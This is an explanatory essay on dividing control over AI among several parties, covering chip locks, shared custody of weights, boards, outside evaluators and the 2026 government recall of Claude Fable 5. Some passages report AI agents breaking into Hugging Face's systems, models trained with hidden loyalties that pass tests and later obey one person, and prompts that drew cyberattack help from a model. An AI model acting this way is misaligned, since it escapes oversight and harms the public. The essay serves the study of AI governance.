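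The approvers could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start with a few major states that must all sign every change to the rules. This stops any of them from using the rules against another, but it also lets the state least worried about risk decide how strict the rules can be.

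The expiry date makes a refusal much more powerful than a presidential veto, which leaves existing law in force. If an approver refused to sign an update, every chip would eventually stop working, and the approver could demand almost anything in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules. With three approvers, two could still refuse the extension until the third gave way. If a single signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to strict new rules, secretly extend the old ones and go on using them in its own data centres.

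Aarne and Petrie also consider deciding changes by *k* of *n* votes. A major state would then want enough votes to block a change alone, which takes *n* − *k* + 1. (They put it at *n* − *k*, but that would leave the others with exactly the *k* votes needed to pass the change.) Another safeguard is a permanent set of basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. These would let a chip do small-scale work even after the rules expired, so no government could use an update to ban all computing.

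Each approver also has to trust the hardware. Two hostile blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. Testers could also take random chips apart. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised chips into its output and testers took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the compromised chips.

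None of this is ready yet. Petrie and colleagues call their proposal "technically quite ambitious" and think that good physical security and verification could take several years. Early versions might rely on seals, cameras and the encryption features of existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but reports no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms for enforcing limits.

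If it worked, the design would provide better means of control than a cloud contract, because it could block one kind of training run and allow everything else. It could also make common rules hard to break. But it could not detect intentions, since the same computation can find a weakness in a computer system for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it.

Keyholders may also misuse their power, because a signing key gives them no particular reason to use it well. A state that was behind in AI would gain from blocking a leader's training run even if the run were safe. A state that had secretly defeated the lock would gain from refusing any update that freed the others from it. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that some states might reject binding rules and prefer an agreement in which chips only report what they have done.

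### Several keys for one set of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Insiders are also a danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people at a developer end up with access to the weights, and recommends limiting access to those who need it, for as long as they need it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests limiting how fast data can leave a data centre. At one megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to transfer, which gives guards time to notice.

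Threshold approval would go further, because no one person could release the weights. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any *k* of *n* people can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. Here the secret would be the key that decrypts the weights. For example, the number 7 can be split among three people using the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each person gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three of five people works the same way with a parabola, which takes three points to fix. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

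Once three holders combine their shares, whoever controls the computer they use has the whole key and could keep it. Guarantee processors would avoid this weakness. In Petrie and colleagues' design, weights leave a chip only in encrypted form, and only approved chips can decrypt them. The holders would sign permission to move the weights to particular chips, and nobody would see the key.

Who the keyholders are matters more than the cryptography. Five employees of one company could stop a thief among them, but the same managers can dismiss all five, so they are not independent if the threat comes from those managers. Outside keyholders, such as the cloud host and a regulator, would be more independent, but they would need a reason to care. A cloud company would have one if the law made it liable for weights stolen from its data centres.

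The rules that bind all the keyholders are also weak. Giving three keys to different holders can protect one model's weights, but the company could train another model and keep all its keys. Shared custody therefore works only alongside some control of compute.

### Agreements between states

Belfield describes four institutions that could extend control over compute beyond a single country:

| Institution | What it would do | Whose power it would check |
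|---|---|---|
| National regulation tied to compute | Require companies to report large training runs and, later, to get approval for them | Developers |
| International AI Agency | Align national rules, monitor them and eventually inspect data centres | National governments |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from states whose regulation the agency has not certified | States that import chips |
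| Partnership led by the United States and its allies | Bring frontier training into one joint, well-guarded project | Companies, by absorbing their projects |

He models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chip agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the national rules, he mentions a proposal for an auditor to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time might be running unreported training, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

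Access to chips gives importing states a reason to accept inspection but no power over the exporters. The United States could refuse chips to a country that broke the rules, and that country would have nothing comparable to withhold. The joint project would reduce the number of rivals. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large companies or single states. That may be right, but the allied members could restrain the United States only if the project needed their consent.

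Aarne and Petrie consider a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's compute by withholding operating licences. They expect states to use the veto mainly as leverage, so that a country that had fallen behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

In their model of whether such agreements would last, two states each get 1 from keeping the agreement. Breaking it starts a race worth *W* to the winner and nothing to the loser, with a chance *c* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the first state to break the agreement wins with probability *p*, breaking it is worth *W*(1 − *c*)*p*. With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 per cent, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if *p* is above 74 per cent. With *W* at 2, 56 per cent is enough. Nobody knows the value of *W*, so the model supports only the modest conclusion that agreements last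 longer when each side can detect a violation and respond before the other gets far ahead.

### Efficiency and smuggling

Better methods let developers train the same model with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model that once took 10²⁶, and a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would miss it. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch many more companies. Belfield concedes that large gains in efficiency, or better ways of training across scattered data centres, would greatly weaken the case for his institutions.

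Smugglers take chips out of the system. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If 1 per cent of ten million chips went missing, smugglers would have 100,000, five times as many as the training run above used.

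*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to find missing chips. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times its reply, which the chip signs with its own built-in key. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer.

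Congress may soon require something similar. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring stocks. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking might not be feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

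### A government that commands every keyholder

The 5 per cent chance of common control was an invented figure, and for American companies it may be too low. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal, and on 17 November the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed the directors. Neither man had any legal power over the appointment. A company that yields to political pressure over its chief executive might also yield over whether to sign a licence.

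A single keyholder, the Commerce Department, already controls chip exports and can allow or block sales without asking Congress. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then. The AI Overwatch Act, also due to go into the defence bill, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That would make Congress, which the president does not appoint, a second keyholder.

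A government can force an act if it commands *k* of the holders, and block one if it commands *n* − *k* + 1. If three of five holders must consent, forcing and blocking each take three, so the government must command no more than two. Some of the other three would probably have to be abroad, perhaps in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, or in Japan. Even those holders would not be entirely beyond the American government's reach. The Match Act, another part of the defence package, would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China, and then apply American controls to the allies' companies.

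## Dividing the decision to train and release a model

A lock on chips or weights can stop people from using a model without permission, but someone still has to decide when to give permission. A developer makes three decisions about each model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff and software use it, and whether to offer it to outsiders. In early December 2026 these people could refuse:

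| Decision | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Train a large model | Managers, directors, and whoever elects the directors | Nobody whose consent the law requires, though a cloud supplier may be able to end its contract |
| Use it internally | The same people | Nobody, as a rule |
| Release it | The same people, and at OpenAI a safety committee | China's internet regulator and the European Commission for their own markets, and the US Commerce Department through export controls |

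Most laws and proposals deal with release, but a model can do harm before that. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers also use their models to help build new ones, so a hidden fault could pass from one model to the next before any outsider had tested either.

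### Boards, a foundation and a trust

Directors can dismiss a chief executive or refuse to fund a training run, so every board has the formal power to stop a model. Whether it would use that power depends partly on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent. A director who blocked a model that these founders wanted could lose their seat at the next annual meeting.

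OpenAI and Anthropic each have an extra body whose job is to put the public ahead of the shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints and can remove all the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms that let the foundation's safety committee halt a release, even of a model that falls within the company's own risk limits. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not the shareholders' returns.

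These powers are unusually clear, but many of the people who hold them would be supervising themselves. At the time of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both. The attorneys general are more independent, since voters elect them and the states pay them. Bonta's lawsuit shows that one of them will take OpenAI to court, though a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

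OpenAI's board had already tried to use its strongest power once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and only one of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial stake in the company. But they never explained their reasons well enough to win over the staff or the public.

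Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. It cannot veto a model directly, so it would have to act through those directors. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, which removes one financial temptation, but it also means they would lose little except their reputations if the Trust gave way. Madison wanted officeholders to have a stronger reason to resist. On one reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust anyway.

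### Who would check the developers from outside

Governments, companies and legislators have proposed or set up many outside checks on developers. The table compares who would choose and pay each one, and what it could lose.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Can it block a release? | What it loses by giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency, under the order of 2 June 2026 | President, with the Senate confirming its director | Congress | No | Little, unless an attack follows |
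| Federal evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint | Commerce Department | Congress | No | Little, since the developer makes the decision |
| Federal testing regime in Anthropic's framework | Federal government | Probably Congress | Yes, and it can reverse one | Public trust, if a model it passed does harm |
| Standards body on the FINRA model | Probably its own members, under a federal regulator | Its members | Perhaps, by expelling a member | The regulator's confidence |
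| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Donors, clients or the developer | No | Reputation |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Developer | Usually the developer | No | Reputation |
| Annual auditors, an idea OpenAI links to Illinois's SB 315 and other state laws | Developer | Developer | No | Reputation |
| Certifiers under California's SB 813 | State attorney general | Probably the developers they certify | No, but they can withhold legal protection | Their licence |
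| Auditors under California's AB 1405 | The company under audit, from a state register | The company under audit | No | Their place on the register |
| European Commission | Member governments and the European Parliament | European Union budget | Yes, in the European market | Authority over that market |

The developer chooses its own checker in four of these rows, and none of those checkers can block anything.

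FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that American stockbrokers must join if they deal with the public. Its members fund it, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI on the same model. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them without much harm. A body for frontier AI might have five or six large members, each paying a sizeable part of its budget, so expelling one would be much harder.

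As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state attorney general license private certifiers. A developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone sued over harm its model had caused. A certifier could withhold that defence by refusing a certificate, but the developer could still release the model. Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies did something similar before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and restrict them from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited.

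The European Commission is the strongest existing outside body. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, demand documents, run its own tests and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. No developer or single government chooses the commissioners, and companies can appeal the Commission's decisions in court. But European law mostly does not regulate research and testing until a company puts a model on the market. An American developer could also avoid the law by not selling a model in Europe.

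### The order of 2 June

Section 3 of President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government early access to certain models. It also has officials work with developers to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model before everyone else. The section explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

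Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and that the draft Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days instead of 30. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that he said at the time he had postponed it because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

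The director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The objection resembles Montesquieu's worry about a judge who also makes the law. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the agency.

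The choice of trusted partners could also become a way of rewarding friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that it might "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was already in such a conflict, because the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

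### Two companies' plans for a federal evaluator

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but could not forbid a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

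The US Constitution has a similar deadline. A bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes within ten days, not counting Sundays, becomes law if Congress is still in session. But the president can veto a bill before the deadline, and CAISI would have no such power.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the plan, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with them. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and CAISI evaluates one model at a time, taking 30 days for each. It would evaluate about 12 of the year's 30 models, and the other 18 would be released without an evaluation. Developers would also gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless its time limit were paused while it waited.

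Khan also worries that federal law could replace state laws too soon. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. There is no agreed way yet to measure some of the dangers CAISI would have to assess, including loss of control of a model. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, developers would for a while face neither. Khan is also sceptical about the annual audits because they would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

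The plan has advantages over the June order. Evaluation would be compulsory, and periodic assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. A published warning could also matter in court. OpenAI opposes a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, so a company that released a model against CAISI's advice might have to explain that decision to a jury.

Anthropic proposed a stronger evaluator eight days later. Khan reports that Anthropic based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify a type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, and can ground it later if it proves unsafe. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could likewise block the deployment of a model that failed its tests, or reverse a deployment that had already begun.

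### The release the government stopped

Two days after Anthropic made that proposal, the government reversed one of the company's own releases. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a limited group. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' citizenship in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

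The Commerce Department used its power over exports, which the order of 2 June had not changed. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Because the restrictions applied to employees, they also covered internal use, which no other outside body in the United States controls.

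The two sides disagree about what led to the order. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 produce information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said the technique revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued, in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned*, that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

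The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (John, 2026), a translated news report.

The government could enforce the recall because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and could obey within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have brought back the copies. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and no public standard set out how serious a flaw had to be to justify a recall. As with the secret early-access framework, outsiders could not tell whether the government was treating the company fairly. Anthropic's request for a regime that could block releases was consistent with its complaint, because it wanted a test it could know about in advance.

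Amazon's part also qualifies the earlier argument about suppliers that own shares. Amazon had a large stake to lose, yet it raised the alarm. Telling officials did it less harm than cutting off its customer would have, and Amazon also sells competing models. But it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests, so the case doesn't show that a part-owner would volunteer bad news.

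### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them roughly the access an employee has. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord of 29 September asked companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord is voluntary (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC article).

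Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

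Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared reviewers would leak trade secrets.

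OpenAI's programme, which it described on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
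- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is carrying out two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire studies models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

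Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies in NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of partners but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

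Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator who relies on employees for information loses some of it if they fear being fired for talking.

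METR's record suggests that an evaluator without a veto can still be useful. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR greater access five months later. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything or delay a model.

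METR's finances help to explain its candour. *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. An evaluator that charged developers would be like an auditor who depends on the managers for next year's contract. Even METR needs each developer's permission for access, so it could lose its best source of information if developers found it too troublesome.

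Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, and the agency can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, had already created its own overseer in 2020. Its Oversight Board hears appeals about which posts the company should remove. The company chose the board's four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. It funded the board through an irrevocable trust of 130 million dollars, so it couldn't take the money back during a dispute. It also promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only had to respond to recommendations about its general rules.

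The board was independent on individual posts from the start. It overturned the company in four of its first five rulings, in January 2021. That May it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but objected that the company had set no end date. Facebook then fixed the suspension at two years. In 2022 the board criticised a programme that gave celebrities and politicians extra review before Meta removed their posts, and Meta accepted most of its recommendations in full or in part. Before the board existed, users had no one outside the company to appeal to.

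On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. He did not seek the board's approval, which its charter did not require. The board first welcomed the change to fact-checking. In April it criticised Meta for announcing the new policies hastily and without showing that it had studied their effects on human rights, and on the same day it ordered the removal of several posts about riots in Britain. The board could still decide what happened to those posts, but Meta could change the rules for every other post.

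The board's supporters can fairly say that its rulings kept their force and that it publicly criticised the company that funded it. But the case shows which powers a company will give an overseer and which it keeps. Embedded evaluators are in a similar position, because a developer can rewrite its safety framework after they find that a model fails to meet it.

### Should an evaluator have a veto?

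The strongest reason for a veto is that a warning may change nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that a developer should not decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. It praises Anthropic for withholding its Mythos model from the public in April, but sees nothing that would reliably make the next company do the same. It also notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity, allegedly without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. ARI favours a safety case, which requires the developer to present evidence that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under such a rule, a missing test would count against release, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model anyway.

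But a veto will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose developers release 20 major models a year, one of them dangerous, and an evaluator objects to 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Over ten years, a veto would stop 8 of the 10 dangerous models and delay 19 of the 190 safe ones. It would be worth having only if the average dangerous release did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as the average wrongful delay.

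If the evaluator can only advise, and developers follow half its advice at random, it stops 4 dangerous models and delays 9.5 safe ones, the same ratio as under a veto. Advice is better than a veto only if developers ignore wrong advice more often than right advice. Developers know their own models well, but a delay costs them just as much when the warning is right, and they have the most reason to dismiss a warning about a model that would make a lot of money.

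Wrongly delaying a model can be dangerous. The partners who received Mythos in April were using it, under the name Project Glasswing, to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before attackers found them. If a regulator had taken three months to decide on the model, those weaknesses would have stayed open for longer. The limited group with access to Mythos 5 also lost it under the June directive.

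A regulator can also come to serve someone other than the public. It may favour the established developers it deals with every day, which can afford long evaluations better than a new company can. A president may use it against a company he dislikes, as Londoño feared. If a single office's approval is always necessary, anyone who wants to influence the industry has reason to target that office, because one successful bribe or threat is enough.

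Madison's answer to a similar problem was a qualified veto. An evaluator could hold a release for, say, 60 days if it published its reasons. Extending the hold would require the consent of a second body appointed by a different authority, and the developer could appeal to a court. Urgent security fixes could be exempt. The evaluator could then delay a dangerous release long enough for others to examine it, and a captured evaluator could do only limited damage by itself.

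Even a well-designed veto over release would not cover decisions made before release, and it might make them more dangerous. If releasing a model became slow and uncertain, a developer would have more reason to keep its best model in-house and use it to do research or build the next one. An evaluator with a veto would therefore also need some authority over internal use. That authority would be harder to enforce, because a company has to announce a product to sell it but can use a model internally without telling anyone.

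## Dividing control over how AI is used

A ruler's orders take effect only if other people carry them out, and sometimes those people refuse. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Within hours, 190 legislators met and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had been slow to act.

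Madison also relied on a check that constitutions don't list, which is that ruling by force takes many willing people. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), he estimated that no country could support an army larger than a hundredth of its population. For the United States, that meant at most 30,000 soldiers against a militia of nearly half a million citizens attached to their own state governments. A president who wanted to rule by force would not have had enough people. AI could make that estimate obsolete by letting a few people act on a scale that used to take thousands.

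### When AI carries out the orders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI surpasses people at most kinds of work, a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, so that military robots would pass every test and later obey him. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to models far better than any others at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use these models to gain power until nobody could stop them.

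Replacing officials with AI matters because officials can each refuse an unlawful order. Suppose such an order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Ten copies of one AI model would probably all decide the same way, because they have the same training. If they did, and the chance of refusal were still 20 per cent, the order would go through 80 per cent of the time. A model that refused 99 per cent of unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than the ten officials, but whoever controls its training could reduce that figure to zero.

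Real officials are less independent than this, and a ruler can often bypass the ones who refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him and sent the troops in under other officers.

Robot armies are still a forecast, but governments have already taken officials out of routine decisions. From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim benefits the agency thought it had overpaid. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and the new system soon reached 20,000 a week. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it produced false debts for people with irregular work. By 2019 the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. At the old pace, staff would have needed more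 than twenty years to handle that many cases.

Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, also shows that human objections can fail. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method would be unlawful, but their colleagues went ahead with it.

### One president and three million employees

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks today's AI is enough to transform the American presidency. The Supreme Court has moved towards the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control everyone who uses executive power (Rozenshtein 2025, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*). In practice, a president can follow twenty or thirty subjects, and nearly 3 million federal employees handle the rest. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing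 would happen.

Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove that practical limit. Staff could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and have it compare every memo and draft rule with his preferences, including on subjects he had never considered. Another model could read employees' messages for signs of dissent. He cites an early example: in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort employees' replies to a mass email. Meta could not have refused to allow this, because Llama's weights are public.

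He also expects AI to expand presidential power. AI-enabled attacks could make emergencies permanent, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. Personalised government messages could drown out a congressional investigation. Military systems could act within seconds, under secret rules and through reasoning nobody can explain, before Congress knows anything has happened.

He also argues that Congress sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only serious cases. Suppose the fine for a minor breach is 1,000 dollars and officials catch one breach in a hundred. The average fine per breach is then 10 dollars. If AI catches every breach, the average rises to 1,000 dollars, although Congress has not changed the law. A president could even claim a constitutional duty to enforce the law fully.

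Rozenshtein listed Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of this expanding power, but the Supreme Court struck them down four months after his lecture, which weakens the example. A model's guess at what the president wants is also not the president's decision. The staff who choose its training data and correct its mistakes would have a great deal of influence, so a few aides might end up exercising control in his name.

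Rozenshtein suggests that friction in the bureaucracy may be "a feature, not a bug". But slow officials obstruct lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and voters who elected a president to change a policy may reasonably resent the delay. A better safeguard would stop only unlawful orders.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings obey the people they work for, but only within the law. They think there is no need to turn statutes into computer code, as older proposals would have done, because current models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. This safeguard may be needed soon. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to reach the federal workforce under this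 administration or a later one.

Deciding what is unlawful is difficult when judges disagree. During 2025, customs officers collected tariffs that lower courts had ruled illegal, while the government appealed. A divided Supreme Court later ruled that the tariffs were illegal. An AI customs officer would have had to either break the law by collecting them or overrule the president while judges still disagreed. Armies usually expect soldiers to refuse only plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under a similar standard, an AI would refuse to take part in a massacre but would collect a disputed tariff. This is probably right, because courts have time to deal with tariffs.

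An AI system's refusal is also weaker than a soldier's. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because he could be prosecuted later. A model does not need a motive if its training makes it refuse, but a government that dislikes the refusal can retrain the model or use another one. Rules about who may change a model, and who must be told of the change, therefore matter as much as the model's behaviour. Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and such audits would also help to catch a government that had quietly removed a refusal.

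### Equal tools for legislatures, courts and auditors

Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, so that no official or company has exclusive access to them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and its auditors can examine 500, or 5 per cent. If AI lets the agency make a million decisions and the auditors still examine 500, they check only 0.05 per cent. Auditors with equally good AI might be able to examine 5 per cent again, if the agency gives them its records.

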